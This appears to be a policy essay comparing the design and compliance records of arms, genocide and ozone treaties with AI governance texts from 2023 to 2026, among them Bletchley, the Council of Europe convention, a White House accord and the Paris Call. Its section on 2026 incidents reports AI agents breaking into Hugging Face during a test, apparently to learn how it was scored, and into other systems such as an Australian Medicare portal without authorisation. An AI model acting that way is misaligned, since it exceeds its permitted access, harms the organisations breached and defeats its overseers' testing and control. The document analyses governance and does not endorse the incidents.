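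Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that the study left out how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. An agreement that disappears from the list may have ended on schedule. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four short agreements on surplus farm produce between 1957 and 1967, and changed the goods and amounts each time. The coffee agreement of 1962 set export quotas for a limited term, and states renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent over that period. In both cases cooperation lasted because the parties could change the terms when an agreement ended. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's random sample that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date.

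Her objection is serious because an agreement's planned end date affects how long it survives and is also related to its legal form. But nobody has added end dates to the data on the 7,966 agreements, so it is unclear whether Nyarko's gap would vanish if the study accounted for them. Koremenos also points out that a government may be happy to stay forever in a treaty that requires little of it. She thinks the coffee agreements arguably required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination does. A long list of parties is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works.

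### Bombs in orbit

No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the Outer Space Treaty banned it in 1967. The Soviet Union came closest with a missile, deployed from 1969 to 1983, that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth. The treaty's wording arguably allowed this.

In February 2024 the American government said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty if deployed, and officials told reporters it was nuclear. They linked the work to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia had launched two years earlier into an unusually high orbit with strong radiation. Russia said the satellite was testing equipment, and President Putin said his country opposed nuclear weapons in space. In April the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm Article IV of the treaty and call on states not to develop nuclear weapons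 for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia said the Council should ban all weapons in space, but its own draft along those lines won only seven votes in May.

The American draft went further than the treaty, which bans placing such weapons in orbit but does not mention developing them. Russia could therefore build the weapon and keep it on the ground without breaking Article IV. Even a launch might be hard to prove without inspections. As far as is publicly known, Russia had still not deployed the weapon by late 2026, so the treaty's record of compliance is intact. But the dispute has shown that other governments can do little under the treaty before a breach happens.

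### The Soviet germ programme

The Soviet Union committed the worst known breach of any of the three arms and environmental treaties. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and about a year later expanded its biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* puts its size at 50,000 people in 52 facilities.

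In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence analysts said in 1980 that the source was a military laboratory, but, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), some allies and independent American experts thought the evidence was thin. Local pathologists had kept autopsy samples, which disproved the meat story when foreign experts examined them, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that military research had caused it.

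For thirteen years, other parties knew of the deaths and suspected the laboratory, whose work the convention banned, but they could not prove a violation. The convention let them consult the Soviet government, which lied, or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention failed to detect the programme and that defectors exposed it.

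The ban may have had some effect despite the Soviet case. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that germ weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared, and credits the convention with much of this. The convention's effect is hard to judge, because most armies doubted that the weapons were useful. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes. Both deny it, and no procedure exists to confirm or refute the charge.

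### Genocide in the courts

For more than forty years governments made almost no use of the right to sue each other under the Genocide Convention. Pakistan brought a case against India in 1973 over prisoners of war and dropped it within months. No government sued Cambodia, a party since 1950, when the Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people between 1975 and 1979. The regime chose many of its victims for their class or politics, and the Convention's definition of genocide does not cover such groups. A court in Phnom Penh convicted two Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide in 2018, but only for crimes against minorities.

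Bosnia broke the pattern in March 1993 by suing Yugoslavia, as Serbia and Montenegro then called their joint state. Within weeks the International Court of Justice ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. In February 2007 the Court found that these killings were genocide, but that Serbia had neither committed them nor been an accomplice. It also found that Serbia had broken the convention by not using its influence over the killers to prevent the genocide, and by not handing over suspects such as General Ratko Mladić. This was the first time the Court had found a state in breach of the convention, but Bosnia received no compensation.

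In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority murdered some 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention in 1975, and every permanent member of the Security Council had joined by 1994. American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks, partly because they feared it would oblige them to act. In November the Council set up a tribunal, which in 1998 became the first international court to convict a person of genocide.

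Governments have used the Court far more often since 2019:

- **Myanmar.** The Gambia sued in November 2019 over the army's expulsion of more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya in January 2020, and ruled in 2022 that a country on another continent could bring the case because every party has an interest in preventing genocide. It held hearings on the substance in January 2026.
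- **Israel.** South Africa sued in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. In 2024 the Court made three sets of orders, which included preventing acts of genocide and letting in aid. It has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide, which Israel firmly denies. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that it had. The Court gave Israel until January 2026 to file its written defence, so a judgment is probably still a long way off.
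- **The United Arab Emirates.** Sudan sued in 2025 and accused the Emirates of arming a militia that was committing genocide in Darfur. The Court dismissed the case within two months, because the Emirates had joined the convention with a reservation against the article that lets states sue.

The last case shows that, because the convention is silent on reservations, a state can use one to keep the Court from hearing a suit. Rwanda had made the same reservation, which defeated a suit by the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2006. Where the Court can hear a case, it can say what the law requires but has no means of its own to enforce it, and its orders did not stop the killing at Srebrenica.

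### The missing CFC-11

Parties to the Montreal Protocol have cut their use of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99 per cent. Russia and some of its neighbours missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. They reported this themselves, and the other parties arranged money to close the plants instead of punishing the countries.

A more worrying breach came to light in 2018. Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, since 2010. But Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues found that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should. Yearly emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, after 2012, because somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

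Campaigners then found Chinese foam factories that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 a second group of scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. The stations could not detect emissions from much of the world, so the source of the rest remains uncertain. The Chinese government raided producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

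The protocol's yearly reports missed this because they contain only what governments know or choose to declare. Scientists caught it because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Anthrax spores inside a laboratory leave no such trace. This difference in how easily violations can be detected comes from the properties of the chemical and the germ, not from anything the negotiators did.

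### Whether treaties change behaviour at all

Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, led a team that spent ten years collecting studies that measured the effects of treaties and published its results in 2022. The team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and kept 224 studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. A member of the team told Nautilus that about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that they covered 53 treaties.

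Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst result, with some studies linking it to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

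Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Effects were largest when states signed, smaller when they ratified and absent when the treaty came into force, which suggests that the public promise matters more than the legal duty. Treaties that many countries negotiated together tended to do worse.

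These findings fit the four treaties fairly well, since the Montreal Protocol has trade penalties and the best record, but they need some caution. To combine studies of very different things, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly a study detected an effect and rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. States also choose which treaties to join, so those that accept sanctions may be the ones that already planned to obey. The method works best when some countries stay out and can serve as a comparison, but every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and nobody can know how many nuclear weapons the Outer Space Treaty kept out of orbit. Poirier and Hoffman say that treaties without enforcement, other than those on trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort. That claim is too strong for a ban that takes little effort and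 covers something rare and catastrophic.

### Keeping the rules up to date

The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the four treaties that its parties have rewritten, and they have done so repeatedly. Its list of controlled chemicals has grown from eight to nearly a hundred. In London in 1990 they added solvents such as carbon tetrachloride, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they added the pesticide methyl bromide and the HCFCs, which industry was using as a temporary replacement for CFCs. They have also used the adjustment clause several times to bring deadlines forward, always by consensus, so they have never needed the majority vote that can bind a dissenting state.

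The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Rich countries must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. More than 160 parties have accepted the amendment, and it could avoid up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century. The protocol's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

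The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have tried for forty years to add what its drafters left out. In 1986 they agreed to send each other yearly reports on high-security laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. A record 117 did so in 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), but more than a third of the parties still did not. In 1995 they began to negotiate a binding protocol on compliance, after Yeltsin's admission and the discovery of Iraq's germ weapons.

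On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) his government argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. According to the Arms Control Association, he added that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The talks might well have failed anyway, because other governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention.

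About eight weeks later, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The attacks did not revive the protocol or lead the United States to accept inspection. That December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate altogether, and the conference broke up without a result.

A new working group started after the 2022 review conference. Verification was one of its seven topics, and it missed its December 2025 target for a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recounts. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the wording, but none of it counts until they agree on all of it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the hardest disputes included export controls on biological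 materials, which some states want to keep and others consider discriminatory. CBW Events adds that the United States had questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification, and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the convention would get a scientific advisory body, a system for sharing technology and another working group to discuss verification, but no inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

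Later agreements have filled some of the gaps in the Genocide Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. The 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court supplied the standing court that the drafters of 1948 had only imagined, but it copied their definition of genocide, which leaves out political groups. The Outer Space Treaty's short articles on rescuing astronauts, paying for damage and registering spacecraft each grew into a separate treaty between 1968 and 1975. The last in the series, the Moon Agreement of 1979, went further and called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. It never had more than about eighteen parties, and Saudi Arabia left it in January 2024. Nobody has closed the gap in Article IV, which permits the missile interceptors that the United States is planning to station in orbit as long as they are not nuclear.

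### Timing, verification or cost

The table adds the landmine ban to the four treaties and lists each treaty's record alongside three possible explanations for it. "Cost" means what a government gives up by obeying.

| Treaty | Timing | Verification | Cost of obeying | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Before | Almost none in orbit | Low, since missiles did the job better | No proven breach |
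| Biological Weapons Convention | Before, on the usual view | None | Low for Washington, high for Moscow | A vast secret breach |
| Genocide Convention | After | None | Nothing for most states, a great deal for a regime set on killing | Several breaches |
| Montreal Protocol | Disputed | Self-reports, plus outside measurements of the air | Moderate, and falling as substitutes improved | Mostly obeyed |
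| Landmine ban | After | Self-reports | Low until 2022, then high near Russia | Five withdrawals |

In these cases, whether a treaty was drafted before or after a disaster is a poor guide to whether it lasted or was obeyed. Of the two pre-disaster treaties, one has held and the other suffered the largest known breach. The two clear post-disaster treaties have both failed, in different ways.

Verification does better, but it does not keep a treaty in force. The American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, and it ended in 2019. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, also had inspections. Russia stopped them in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Wan and colleagues note. They also find that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms agreements they examined have no oversight at all. Inspectors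 did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons, though they made it possible to show that it had and to suspend some of its rights under the convention. Verification does seem to limit how long cheating can continue. Outsiders exposed the CFC-11 producers after about six years and emissions soon fell, whereas the Soviet germ programme lasted almost two decades.

The explanation that best fits the record is how much a state gives up by obeying. Its serious weakness is that, after a breach, it is easy to decide that obeying must have been a heavy burden, much as a rational design theorist can find a problem to match any clause. The landmine ban is a fairer test, because a map would have shown in advance which members would face the most pressure to leave. Every state that left borders Russia, and none of the parties in Africa or Latin America followed. Norway also borders Russia but stayed,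 so the burden of obeying is not the only factor. The germ weapons ban is another check, since British and American officials wrote before the treaty existed that they could do without the weapons, and both governments appear to have kept it.

What a country gives up by obeying a treaty can also change. In 1967, a nuclear explosion in orbit was a poor way to attack a city, and there were few satellites to hit. Now more than 10,000 satellites are working, and Western armies depend on them for communications and targeting. A country that has fewer satellites and relies on them less could gain a lot from a weapon that can disable thousands at once. If countries obey treaties because they give up little by doing so, the Outer Space Treaty is in more danger now than it has ever been.

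## What AI agreements written so far contain

Governments and companies have made written commitments about AI since 2023, and these texts can be compared on the same six features as the older treaties. Only one of the main texts is a treaty. The rest are declarations, which are not legally binding but show what the signatories were willing to promise in public. Several incidents with AI systems became known in the summer of 2026, so some of the texts were written before a possible trigger and some after it.

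### Texts from before the summer of 2026

The **Bletchley Declaration** came out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the European Union. They agreed that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the risks together and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. The declaration ranks lowest for precision on Abbott and colleagues' scale, because no government could show that another had broken it. It has no verification or enforcement, and its only provision for change was a plan to meet again.

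The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, led to the more definite **Frontier AI Safety Commitments**. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them.

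The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council's member governments adopted the text in May 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that September. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members.

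Like the ozone convention of 1985, the Council of Europe's AI convention sets aims and leaves the means to each government. Parties must take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The rules apply to AI that public authorities use. For private companies, a government may apply the same rules or choose "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. Parties must report to each other within two years of joining and regularly after that, but there are no inspections. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, and a party can leave on three months' notice.

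### The 2026 incidents as a possible trigger

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four other cases, in which its Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

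The Hugging Face break-in did real harm, so it passes the first test of timing, but an intrusion into one company's computers is hard to call a disaster. It was closer to a warning shot, a term OpenAI itself used, according to the Los Angeles Times. It also passes the second test, since anyone who drafted a text after August could have known of it. The cause is only partly settled. Nobody disputes whose agents did it, but California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, and a court will have to decide that.

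Frontier AI had already been on the diplomatic agenda since Bletchley when the break-in happened, but the break-in may have influenced what governments wrote. On 21 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leaders wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

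Pressure also came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and said that the leading companies were moving too fast (Helsinki Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation*, 2026).

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September President Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

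- **Internal controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as in use.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor** to assess the controls independently.
- **A committee of the company's board** to receive reports from all of them.

The accord also states that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Mascellino links this sentence to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is the clearest sign that the incidents changed the wording of an agreement.

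The accord is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Verification is weak by treaty standards, since the auditor reports to the company's own board and a rival or foreign government would not necessarily learn the findings.

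President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the **Paris Call** on 9 November. The published lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies. Some governments may have joined late, since Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the text stays open to new signatories. Both lists include Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

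In the Paris Call's firmest promise, developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out systems at that stage, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

Other promises are looser. Developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that thinks its present practice is good enough could sign without changing anything. Signatories also promise to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive, in a standard format, and policymakers promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

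The signatories of the Paris declaration "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks and failures to control AI, and of exploring whether a new mechanism for this would help. But after Chernobyl, states accepted a duty to tell their neighbours "forthwith" about nuclear accidents. The Paris declaration would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

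### Bridgetown and the United Nations

Two weeks later Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The summit's call to action mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of processors that would give every country some computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said they had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Poorer countries made similar demands in the ozone and pandemic talks, when they wanted money or vaccines in return for accepting new duties.

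At the close of the summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and "near misses". The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for checking risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

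The UN already has two bodies that could prepare such a framework, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set them up in 2025 to provide evidence and a forum for discussion, and neither can impose rules. A year would be quick for a broad agreement. States adopted the Chernobyl conventions in five months, but those were short and covered a narrow subject. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years, and an annex is still unfinished.

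In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short and clear but has no provision for checking that either country complies.

### The texts before and after July 2026

The table compares the four main texts on frontier AI or AI in general. Bridgetown is not in it because its call to action is mostly about investment.

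| Feature | Bletchley, 2023 | Council of Europe, 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binds states that ratify | None | None |
| Scope | Risks of frontier AI | Government use; companies as each state decides | Frontier models, in training and use | Frontier models, including internal use |
| Precision | Very low | Low: each state picks its measures | Moderate: four named controls, no limits on risk | Low: many duties apply "where appropriate" |
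| Verification | None | Reports to other parties | Outside auditor, who reports to the company's board | Outside evaluation; some results published |
| Enforcement | None | No penalties between states | None | None |
| Adjustment | Further summits | Every party must accept | Regular meetings on standards | Open to new signatories |
| Exit | Nothing to leave | Three months' notice | Nothing to leave | Nothing to leave |

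The later texts look more practical, though much of their content predates the incidents. They cover auditors, shutdown mechanisms and alerts, while the Bletchley signatories mostly promised to study the problem. But in October 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, had published a voluntary code that asked companies to share information about incidents and use independent outside testers. As in Kingdon's account of policymaking, a new problem seems to have brought attention to proposals that specialists had ready.

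The sentence about hacking in the White House accord looks new, as does the emphasis on shutting down models that a company uses only internally. These additions cover what went wrong in the summer, much as the Geneva Protocol covered the gas cylinders used at Ypres and the 2005 health regulations covered SARS. The scope of the agreements has again changed more readily than their enforcement.

The newer texts are not stricter in every respect. The companies at Seoul promised to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, and the Paris Call has no equivalent promise. Five of the accord's six companies had signed the Seoul commitments at their launch, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The accord adds auditors and a board committee, but no point at which a company must stop developing a model.

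Besides the incidents, the period from 2023 to 2026 brought far more capable models, and the signatories differ from one text to the next. The Bletchley Declaration had to suit both Washington and Beijing. The Paris Call did not need to suit either government, which might have allowed a much stronger text, but companies signed it as well as governments, and they had their own reasons to prefer words like "appropriate".

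### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiations on AI concern autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

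States agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a group of government experts, open to all of them, and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". This wording let them work on a text without deciding whether it would be binding.

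The group made more progress on substance than on legal form. Its Dutch chair kept a running draft, and by December 2025 the members had provisionally agreed on how to characterise an autonomous weapon, though nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

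Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Not all of them wanted a binding treaty. By the middle of the review conference in November, 98 countries supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes some of the 98 as only open to negotiating one.

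The five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposals for negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the faster timetable.

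*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of a mandate for negotiations on AI weapons changed over several days. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the mandate in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed, and had proposed weaker words beside them. On Friday afternoon a new draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that meant. During the night supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

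At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference accepted the revised text on Saturday 21 November. The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties will decide that by consensus.

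The United States and Russia wanted a weak result for somewhat different reasons. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and raised procedural objections. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. It changes the 2023 mandate only slightly, by allowing the group to write an instrument rather than just elements of one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

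It is hard to say whether the talks on autonomous weapons come before or after a disaster. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls the weapons "already a reality". But Swissinfo reports that the UN and the ICRC, at a press conference before the review, could not confirm that anyone had ever used one. Journalists have described Ukrainian drones with AI and American use of AI to find targets in the Middle East, but a person may still have decided to attack in those cases. The damage looks the same whether or not a person made the decision, so outsiders may not be able to tell when the harm that the treaty is meant to prevent has begun.

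The incidents of the summer had no visible effect on the result in Geneva. The United States accepted only voluntary commitments on frontier AI in September and argued for voluntary norms on weapons in November. Several armies are already building the weapons, so they would have to give up more under a ban than they did under the ban on blinding lasers. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them in another forum. Supporters of a landmine ban did that in 1996, after talks under the same convention produced only limits on the use of mines, and they had a treaty a year later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

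## What the historical record predicts for an AI agreement

Governments have so far accepted only weak rules on frontier AI, and people who want stronger ones disagree about what would change that. Some expect little progress until there is a disaster. Others want binding limits before one, partly because they doubt that governments would learn the right lesson from it. Other writers think the timing of a disaster matters less than how well governments have prepared for it.

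### Waiting for a crisis

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI governance, argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. He traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons largely to the trenches of 1914–1918. He sees climate change as a worrying precedent because governments still struggle to act on it even though scientists broadly agree. AI moves faster and has no such consensus. He also says attention faded after the Bletchley summit. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and many attendees thought the 2025 summit resembled a trade show.

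His claim is strongest for organisations. No disaster put the Outer Space Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention or the ban on blinding lasers on the agenda, and none of the three created a body to check compliance. But two of his examples fit loosely. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA opened only in 1957. International inspections for poison gas began only in the 1990s, after the Cold War. If the gap can be that long, some crisis will precede almost any institution.

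There are counterexamples. States agreed to create the World Trade Organization in 1994 after years of talks, and no war or crash prompted the decision. Chesterman himself cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. He also notes that in 2026 worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange government checks on frontier models before release. The checks are voluntary and the tests are secret, but the administration had previously shown little interest in doing them.

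### Agreeing on red lines first

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a campaign for governments to act before a serious incident. CeSIA, the French group that criticised the Paris Call, runs it with The Future Society, a non-profit. They launched it at the UN in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The signatories asked for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, said the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

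The organisers' main reason is that some harms cannot be undone. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on an OECD website, argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in a permanent loss of human control. The organisers add that delay leaves fewer technical and political options. They also think that rival governments share an interest in avoiding cross-border disasters, so all of them could accept at least a short list of bans.

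The campaign's historical precedents only partly support its case. Cold War rivals agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, but nobody could check compliance with it. Governments have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but states negotiated it after armies had used gas in several wars. The landmine ban also followed great harm. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is a clearer case of acting early, but it is not binding, and states settled for it after failing to agree on a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to what the campaign wants because it has inspections and no nuclear war prompted it, but its negotiators had the example of Hiroshima.

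Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the campaign for leaving the red lines to governments. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should define them together, and offer examples such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human permission. The vagueness is defensible as a starting point, since the ozone convention was even vaguer, but much work remains on the definitions. According to the OECD post, self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions, while "power-seeking" is much harder because a system may gather computing power for a harmless task that a user set.

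With less than a month to go, no agreement of this kind exists. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

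### Warnings that governments ignore or misread

Some people who work on AI safety believe governments don't need a disaster to prompt them to act. They argue that most disasters threaten people other than politicians, whereas an AI beyond human control could kill politicians too, so leaders will act once they understand the danger. They compare this with the atomic bomb, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. But the first governments to understand that power tried to build the bomb, which weakens the comparison.

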